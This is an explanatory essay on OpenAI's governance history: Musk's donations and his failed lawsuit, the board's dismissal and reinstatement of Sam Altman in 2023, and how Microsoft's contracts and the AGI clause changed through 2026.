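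In January 2018 the founders considered raising money by selling digital tokens, then dropped the idea. Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" relative to Google and endorsed a proposal to attach it to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. The other founders did not want this. Musk left the board in February. In April Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, which said that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and that it expected to need substantial resources. The draft did not commit OpenAI to remaining solely a nonprofit, and Musk answered, "Sounds fine".

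Altman found the money through a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI announced in March 2019. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on profits up to a fixed cap. The nonprofit controlled the partnership as its general partner and would own all returns above the cap. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would therefore affect investors only if OpenAI became enormously successful, in which case most of the gains were supposed to go to the nonprofit.

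The partnership also had rules for conflicts between profit and the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. When the partnership was announced, the board had eight members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company.

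On paper, this structure prevented what Brockman and Sutskever had feared, because no founder could control OpenAI through majority ownership. The nonprofit's board held formal power and used it to dismiss Altman in 2023.

Altman had sent Musk the draft announcement five days before the launch. On launch day, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion, he complained of a "bait and switch". Altman answered that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the for-profit arm, and had seen no other way to raise enough capital.

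### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for an agreed charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, a gain that it would be unfair to let the defendants keep. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The Decoder (2026) puts the sum at $134 billion.

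Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending. At a hearing reported by Fortune (2025), she asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

She refused the order in March 2025. Courthouse News reports that she found only a series of emails, and no contract or gift document setting terms, but rejected OpenAI's position that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as writing that whether a charitable trust existed was a "toss-up".

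Observers disagreed about how close Musk had come to winning the injunction. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that the judge would have granted it if Musk had clearly had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest was more cautious in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). He thought the judge saw a possible trust and a possible serious flaw in the conversion, but needed more evidence.

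In January 2026 the judge sent the central claims to trial. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that they included fraud, breach of charitable trust, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach.

The trial ran from 27 April to 18 May 2026. According to the Daily Journal, Musk testified that he had lent the venture his time, money and reputation. He said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's founders said Musk had known of their plans all along.

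A nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the case. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates for those claims were August 2021 and August 2022, and International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the same dates. The cut-off for a third claim was November 2021. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known far earlier.

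Musk sent his "bait and switch" message in October 2022, within all these periods, so his claims would have been in time if they had first arisen then. The jury must have placed the relevant events earlier. The 2019 announcement is an obvious candidate because Musk had seen it in draft, but the jurors did not have to say which events they relied on.

The jury ruled only on timing, so the court never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether the founders had breached one, or whether anyone had enriched himself unlawfully. The verdict therefore leaves open whether there was a binding founding promise.

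Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so. The appeal that International Business Times reported as under way in summer 2026 was by Musk's company xAI in a separate trade secrets case. If Musk appeals and wins on timing, he will probably still have to prove in a lower court that the promise was made and broken.

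### Why the founders' understanding was hard to enforce

The founders agreed that OpenAI should benefit humanity but never recorded which changes would violate that purpose. It is compatible with a pure nonprofit, a nonprofit that controls a business, and perhaps an ordinary company with a charity beside it. Musk had favoured the last of these in 2015 and had negotiated over a for-profit in 2017. A judge would have had to work out from informal emails which version he had funded. A short signed agreement could have settled much of this, for example by stating that the nonprofit must always keep a majority of the votes or return Musk's money.

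Such a page could also have made clear when a breach occurred. OpenAI changed in steps, with the partnership in 2019, a much higher valuation by 2022 and the restructuring in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may look unreasonable, since the nonprofit is still in charge and little has gone wrong. If he waits until the change is unmistakable, the deadline for suing may have passed. Waiting also makes the remedy more drastic. By the time of the verdict, Musk was asking a court to unwind the restructuring of a company worth $852 billion.

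Without a document to rely on, Musk had only the influence that came from what he could withhold. While he sat on the board and paid many of the bills, his co-founders had good reason to take his view of the mission seriously. After he left in 2018 and other investors provided money, OpenAI lost little by displeasing him. Founding xAI in 2023 also made it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to question his motives, and their lead counsel called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

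In 2019 OpenAI put some of its promises in writing, including the nonprofit's control and the priority of the OpenAI Charter over profit. Investors and employees signed these documents, but Musk did not, because he had turned down a stake.

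## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that OpenAI's board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The board fired him in November, and he returned as chief executive five days later. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that the board had turned out to be unable to fire him. The board had the legal power to do so, and no court or regulator intervened before the directors gave way. The episode is therefore the clearest test so far of how much control a board's formal power gives it over an AI company.

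### Six directors and a majority of four

The nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman from the board, without either man taking part.

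OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The majority could act by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned. A majority of the six-member board was four, so the four directors who removed Altman needed every one of their votes. Investors and staff did not elect the directors and could not remove them.

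The group's four votes were a majority only because three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had recently left. On the earlier board of nine, the group would have needed a fifth vote. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

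In its announcement, the board gave Altman's lack of candour as its reason but included no example (OpenAI, 2023). It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". Fortune (2023) soon afterwards quoted an explanation that attributed the decision to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board and ruled out the company's security and privacy practices as the cause.

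### From Friday to Wednesday

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that he was being dismissed, five to ten minutes before he lost his job. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, reportedly heard one minute before the public. According to Brockman, whose account Fan and Nguyen repeat, Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance.

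The board had expected Brockman to stay on as president and report to Murati, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures by that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

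By Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return. Altman gathered advisers, lawyers and former staff at his house to plan it, and insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign. The board reportedly agreed in principle, then let a deadline pass.

Sutskever recalled that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

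In another meeting, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, because closing its business might sometimes be the best way for a nonprofit to benefit humanity. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that this was definitely not such a case.

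On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. By then Murati was planning to rehire both men. She and two other senior executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly declined. This made Shear OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. He said he would investigate Altman's dismissal. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

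On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group inside Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI's staff published the letter in which they threatened to follow. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees (about 96%), and a slightly later count gives 745 out of 770 (about 97%). The staff told the board that it lacked the competence to oversee the company. They demanded that all the directors resign, that Altman and Brockman return, and that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Hurd, the former OpenAI director. Murati, Lightcap and Kwon signed, as did Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

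With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a legal majority after Sutskever changed sides. They could have kept Shear in office and let the staff leave.

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees of an unlisted company can seldom sell their shares, so a sale like this may be their only chance for years. Someone with a claim to 0.01% of the company would have held $8.6 million on paper. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and several investors considered writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after Altman returned.

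Late on Tuesday, the two sides reached an agreement in principle. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again and Brockman was president. Taylor became chair of a new three-member board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at this stage, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. The staff got what mattered most to them, Altman's return, but not everything they had asked for.

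### The directors' reasons

During those five days, the public learned almost nothing about why the directors had dismissed Altman. Most of what we know comes from interviews Toner gave in 2024 and testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. In their coverage of the trial, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she described a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than a single decisive act. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, which hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. In May 2024 she had also said that Altman concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund from the directors, and that two executives had described his behaviour to them as psychological abuse.

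In a recorded deposition, McCauley said she was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and senior managers' complaints to the board. The directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them, and she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. When she joined in 2018, she had been cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure, which she believed was designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if management kept the board informed.

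After Sutskever discussed his concerns about Altman with the three outside directors, one or all of them (he thought most likely D'Angelo) asked him for supporting screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He recommended dismissal. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

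Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and her testimony supported the memo's main theme. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that she felt he had undermined her.

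Some of the complaints concerned safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. One section of Sutskever's memo dealt with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal, and the DSB, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the matter. At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further and alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. But Schizer assumed the allegation was true and had no first-hand knowledge of it.

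Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He had relied on Murati and never asked Kwon. His memo had suggested that the directors speak to several other people, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The safety complaint therefore remains an allegation. The broader complaint about Altman's candour is better supported, because Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all made it under oath, although Sutskever's version depended heavily on Murati's.

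### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied the central charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) quotes him as testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". He called himself honest and trustworthy, said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial* notes that several witnesses had by then called him untruthful. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide which account was true.

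The closest thing to an outside judgment came from WilmerHale, a law firm hired by Taylor and Summers. OpenAI announced the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but that the former directors had acted within their discretion. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety. Altman rejoined the board, which also gained three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

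A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it has no obligation to do so, so the main finding doesn't show that the four directors were mistaken, much less that Altman had been candid with them. Outsiders also can't check how the lawyers reached that finding. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved in the process disputed this.

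Taylor and Summers also got their board seats through the settlement that restored Altman, and by the time the review began, the company had strong reasons to want the matter closed. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but it is hard to judge without a written report.

### Why the staff could act faster than the board could explain

The condition for self-enforcement applies to two relationships in this case. Altman was supposed to keep the board informed, and the board needed staff and investors to keep cooperating.

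The directors were slow to detect any breach by Altman because they heard about important events late or by accident. The evidence that finally persuaded them came from two insiders, Sutskever and Murati. They then took a long time to act together, because Sutskever had to wait for the board's membership to change. Altman lost little when they dismissed him, because others reversed the decision within a week. If a chief executive can expect his staff to bring him back, the threat of dismissal gives him little reason to be candid.

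The staff, in contrast, had nothing to investigate, since everyone learned of the dismissal at the same moment and could see who was resigning over it. Their main demands, that Altman and Brockman return and the directors resign, were also easy to state. The growing list of signatures reassured anyone who hesitated, and because it included senior managers, nobody was likely to suffer for signing. If the revolt had failed, the signatories could have expected jobs at Microsoft, so the punishment for failed rebels, *r* in the earlier model, was close to zero.

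The directors probably did not breach any agreement with the staff, since nobody had promised employees that Altman would stay. The mechanism works just as well without a breach, as long as enough people object to a decision and can make it too damaging to maintain.

The directors had a much harder case to present, because it rested on a pattern of many small incidents that took dozens of pages to follow. Their evidence came largely from Murati, who was running the company on their behalf, and publishing it would have exposed her. They had also not verified all of it, so Altman might have rebutted some points in public. These are plausible reasons for their silence, though they may have had others, such as legal advice. Employees had to decide on Monday whether to sign without having seen the case against Altman.

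The board also had not prepared for resistance. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". In terms of the condition, the directors badly underestimated *c*, the chance that the other side would act together.

Investors had fewer people to coordinate than the staff did, and some were already in touch with Altman. They had no votes, but according to Fortune (2023) they could apply public and private pressure, withhold future funding where their contracts allowed it and, in Microsoft's case, cut off the computing power that OpenAI ran on. Microsoft publicly reaffirmed the partnership and did not have to threaten a cutoff. It made the staff's threat to leave believable by hiring Altman and offering jobs to his colleagues, and gave up little by doing so.

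### Four competing explanations

Many observers thought the directors were right to have the power to dismiss the chief executive but had used it badly. Experts told Fortune that the result was a governance mess, without the order a board should aim for when it replaces a chief executive. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points to the board's small size and inexperience, and quotes Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo, who said comparable companies have eight to 15 directors. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed inexperience. The directors failed to find an interim chief executive who would support them for even three days, and they never gave the staff a concrete example of what Altman had done.

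Some of these apparent mistakes were also precautions. With exactly four votes, the group needed every member, and a warning to Microsoft or Brockman might have given Altman time to win over one of the four. Secrecy before the vote therefore made sense, but the failure to plan for the days after it is harder to defend.

A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors either. Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone because she had supplied much of it, and Sutskever had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. They evidently came to think that losing the company would be worse than keeping Altman. Ordinary employees might have reacted differently if they had read the memo, but the decisions of the two best-informed people give little support to the idea that better communication would have been enough.

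A second explanation is that the staff's financial stake in OpenAI decided the matter. Time lists employees, with their valuable equity, among the groups whose pressure restored Altman. The timing fits, because the staff letter appeared while a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was in danger. The threat to leave for Microsoft may also have been partly a bluff, since press reports later suggested that employees were very reluctant to work there. If so, they were more likely trying to save the company, including their shares in it, than to follow Altman anywhere.

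But we would expect the same letter from people who sincerely believed in Altman or feared for their life's work. Sutskever had a large stake, which ABC7 News reports he put at about $7 billion by May 2026, yet he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. To separate the motives, we would need to know whether employees with few or no shares signed less often. No such breakdown is public, and with 96% or 97% signing, the difference can't have been large. Money probably made the revolt larger and faster, but the evidence doesn't show that the revolt would have failed without the share sale.

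A more favourable view is that the staff exercised a legitimate check on four directors who answered to nobody. The staff knew the company's work better than the outside directors did, and had just seen the board change chief executives twice without convincingly explaining why. The signatories rejected the charge that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. If the board really was incompetent, no shareholder or member had the power to replace it, and a threat to leave was the only remedy available.

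One difficulty with this view is that the employees judged the dismissal without the evidence for it. They could tell that the directors had explained themselves badly, but not whether they were right about Altman. Another is that the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is meant to benefit people outside the company, while employees with shares have their own interest in how fast the company grows. Near-unanimity is also weaker evidence of conviction than it looks. Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and once most colleagues have signed a public letter, not signing takes some courage.

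The remaining explanation is that the structure itself failed. Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune (2023) that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft, regardless of its governance documents, by relying on that one company for most of its cash and computing power. He added that if the board asked Altman to return and then resigned, this would prove the structure had failed. Toner and McCauley later reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. They argued, as quoted in Time, that self-regulation without outside oversight will end up "unenforceable" under profit pressure, and that governments must play an active part.

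The legal part of the structure worked as its designers intended. Four directors, none with a majority stake and three with no stake at all, removed the head of a company worth more than $80 billion, and no investor could veto the decision. The directors also won concessions in the settlement, as Altman lost his board seat for almost four months and had to submit to a review. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

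The structure gave the board no way to run the company after dismissing Altman. This weakness and the directors' mistakes made each other worse. A more experienced board might have negotiated better terms or kept Murati's support, but the staff could still have left together, and a partner was ready to employ them. To make the dismissal last, the directors needed a successor the staff would work for and a supply of computing power that did not come from a company that wanted Altman back.

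## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft had no vote on the board that dismissed Altman. Its power came from contracts that made it OpenAI's largest investor, its only supplier of cloud computing (processing power rented in another firm's data centres) and the main licensee of its technology. Unlike Musk, Microsoft had signed agreements with OpenAI and could sue if OpenAI broke them.

### What Microsoft paid and received

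Judge Gonzalez Rogers described the early terms in the January 2026 ruling that sent Musk's case to trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, in return for up to $20 billion of its profits. Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and became the exclusive cloud computing supplier to both the partnership and the nonprofit. For one year, Microsoft had the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not open-source that model during the year.

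Two larger investments followed, each with more computing capacity and wider rights to the technology.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The caps add up to $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion invested. Four annual increases would have raised the cap on the 2023 investment alone to about $124 billion. The nonprofit was supposed to receive whatever exceeded the caps, so each increase raised the amount investors could receive first. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had doubted from the start that OpenAI's cap would limit investors much. In a 2019 email that GeekWire, a technology news site, found among the court exhibits, she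 noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud services to OpenAI than from the investment.

Computing was OpenAI's main expense, and it had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, so much of Microsoft's investment probably paid for Microsoft's own services.

By 2023 Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell it. Nadella testified that this access was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, while OpenAI's outside directors had nothing comparable.

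### Influence without a vote

Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. It could still block some of the board's most important choices. According to GeekWire's description of an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" required approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. These decisions included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so no majority was possible without it.

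The veto did not let Microsoft initiate decisions, and it evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive, since the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

OpenAI's need for more money also gave Microsoft influence over its everyday priorities, whether or not a contract set them. Murati testified that in 2022 the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said OpenAI must reach it to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

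During the November 2023 negotiations over his return, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask about possible directors. Nadella rejected two candidates, whom GeekWire identified from his later testimony as Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella said he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March.

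Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "too risky" to let Larry Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted Summers anyway. Although Microsoft had no formal right to help choose the directors, who were supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', the messages show that it had a good deal of influence over the choice.

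### The clause that excluded AGI

The original terms gave the nonprofit one contractual protection that Microsoft could not remove by investing more. When the companies announced their partnership in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to the models that followed, and the nonprofit could decide how to use the technology without its main investor.

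Deciding when AGI had arrived was difficult. The software developer Willison (2026) traces the wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The OpenAI Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but included no test for it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a much narrower definition in the companies' unpublished 2023 agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

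Under this definition, OpenAI's directors would have had to show that its systems could earn $100 billion, though the company did not have to earn it first. OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder noted, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The sum is also close to Microsoft's original caps of $92 billion. Microsoft would therefore have lost access at about the point when OpenAI could pay it nearly everything it was owed, which made the clause far less threatening than the Charter's definition suggests.

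The Information also quoted a source who said Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was correct, Microsoft would have lost very little from an early declaration of AGI. The source's account is hard to reconcile with other descriptions of the clause, including Fortune (2025), which reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

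Even with a looser definition, the directors would have struggled to use the clause. Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court, and the board would have had to defend a disputed scientific judgment against the company whose computers ran its models. Investors and employees with a financial stake would have feared for the business, and in November 2023 the staff's threat to quit had helped force the board to reinstate Sam Altman. The only penalty the clause allowed was cutting Microsoft off from all future models, which was too severe to be a believable threat.

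Even if the board was unlikely to declare AGI, the possibility gave it leverage, mostly because Microsoft would make concessions to remove the risk. If Microsoft valued its rights after AGI at $100 billion and saw a 5% chance of losing them through a declaration, for example, it would have been willing to give up as much as $5 billion to remove the clause. Microsoft made concessions when OpenAI renegotiated the contract in 2025 and 2026.

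### The October 2025 terms

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that this was one of the major decisions that needed Microsoft's approval. OpenAI had little time, because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would have given Microsoft a larger stake. For example, a claim worth $50 billion would convert into a third of a company valued at $150 billion, but only 14% of one valued at $353 billion. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment diluted to about 27%. OpenAI (2025) valued the stake at roughly $135 billion. The new shares had no cap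 on their returns.

Nadella acknowledged in court that Microsoft now owned more of OpenAI's for-profit company than the nonprofit did. But the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

Under the new contract, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. In announcing this, the companies did not explain who would choose the experts. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would therefore no longer deprive Microsoft of the models themselves. It would end three lesser benefits:

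- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure, its cloud service
- the share of revenue that OpenAI paid to Microsoft
- access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case

The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. After verification, OpenAI might therefore still have been able to keep an advanced system from Microsoft by not releasing it. However, Microsoft retained its rights to model weights and architecture, and it is unclear how the two provisions would have worked together.

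Each company also became freer to work without the other. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, subject to limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon Web Services.

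### The April 2026 amendment

The remaining exclusivity soon caused a dispute. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that this would violate the Azure contract. Microsoft considered legal action but, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), did not sue. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves.

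OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same summary of the amendment on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, but new products must still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

The summary never uses the term AGI. Under the terms it describes, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so declaring AGI can no longer stop them. A declaration can't end Microsoft's exclusivity either, because Microsoft has none left, and the licence already covered models developed after AGI. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times the same thing, in an article republished by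 The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). That is the most reasonable reading, although the companies did not publish the contract or explicitly announce that they had deleted the clause.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would also phase out the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except where Microsoft needed it to sell products. If so, OpenAI no longer has to declare AGI to keep much of its unreleased research to itself.

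Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue at the existing rate, reportedly also 20%, up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue. A person familiar with Microsoft's position described the trade as "exclusivity in return for certainty".

### Which threats were credible

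Before 2023, Microsoft's most believable threat was to refuse to provide more money. It had turned OpenAI down in 2017, when an executive called the cost of a large computing project "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. Scott worried the following year that OpenAI might leave for Amazon. Once OpenAI accepted Microsoft as its exclusive supplier in 2019, it could no longer carry out a threat to leave without breaking the contract.

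In November 2023 Microsoft could threaten to hire OpenAI's staff or to cut off its computing power. The threat to hire was credible because Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary and put the cost at roughly $25 billion. The threat of a cutoff was less credible because Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, and Nadella testified that the partnership had involved "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". During the crisis he told an interviewer that Microsoft had all the rights and capability it needed, and was "below them, above them, around them". The American Bazaar reports that he later said he had been trying to reassure customers. But if Microsoft could keep the products running without OpenAI, it had less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than the directors did. The directors' own threat under the contract, to declare AGI, was not believable during the crisis.

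Microsoft's veto gave it a strong position in 2025. If it had refused consent, its existing contract would have stayed in force while OpenAI risked losing the SoftBank money. But refusing would also have hurt Microsoft, because a poorly funded OpenAI would have been a worse investment and a smaller customer. OpenAI could threaten to keep the AGI clause, which it might not have been able to use effectively against Microsoft but could still trade for concessions.

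Since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to threaten to take new business to another cloud provider, and its contract with Amazon makes this credible. Cutting off OpenAI's computing would now hurt Microsoft badly. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026). An analysis covered by Corden (2026) suggests that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI. However, Microsoft has begun to build its own frontier models, which Sweezy (2026) presents as a way to rely on OpenAI less. OpenAI's nonprofit has given up its only contractual means of withholding AGI from Microsoft, the company's largest outside investor.

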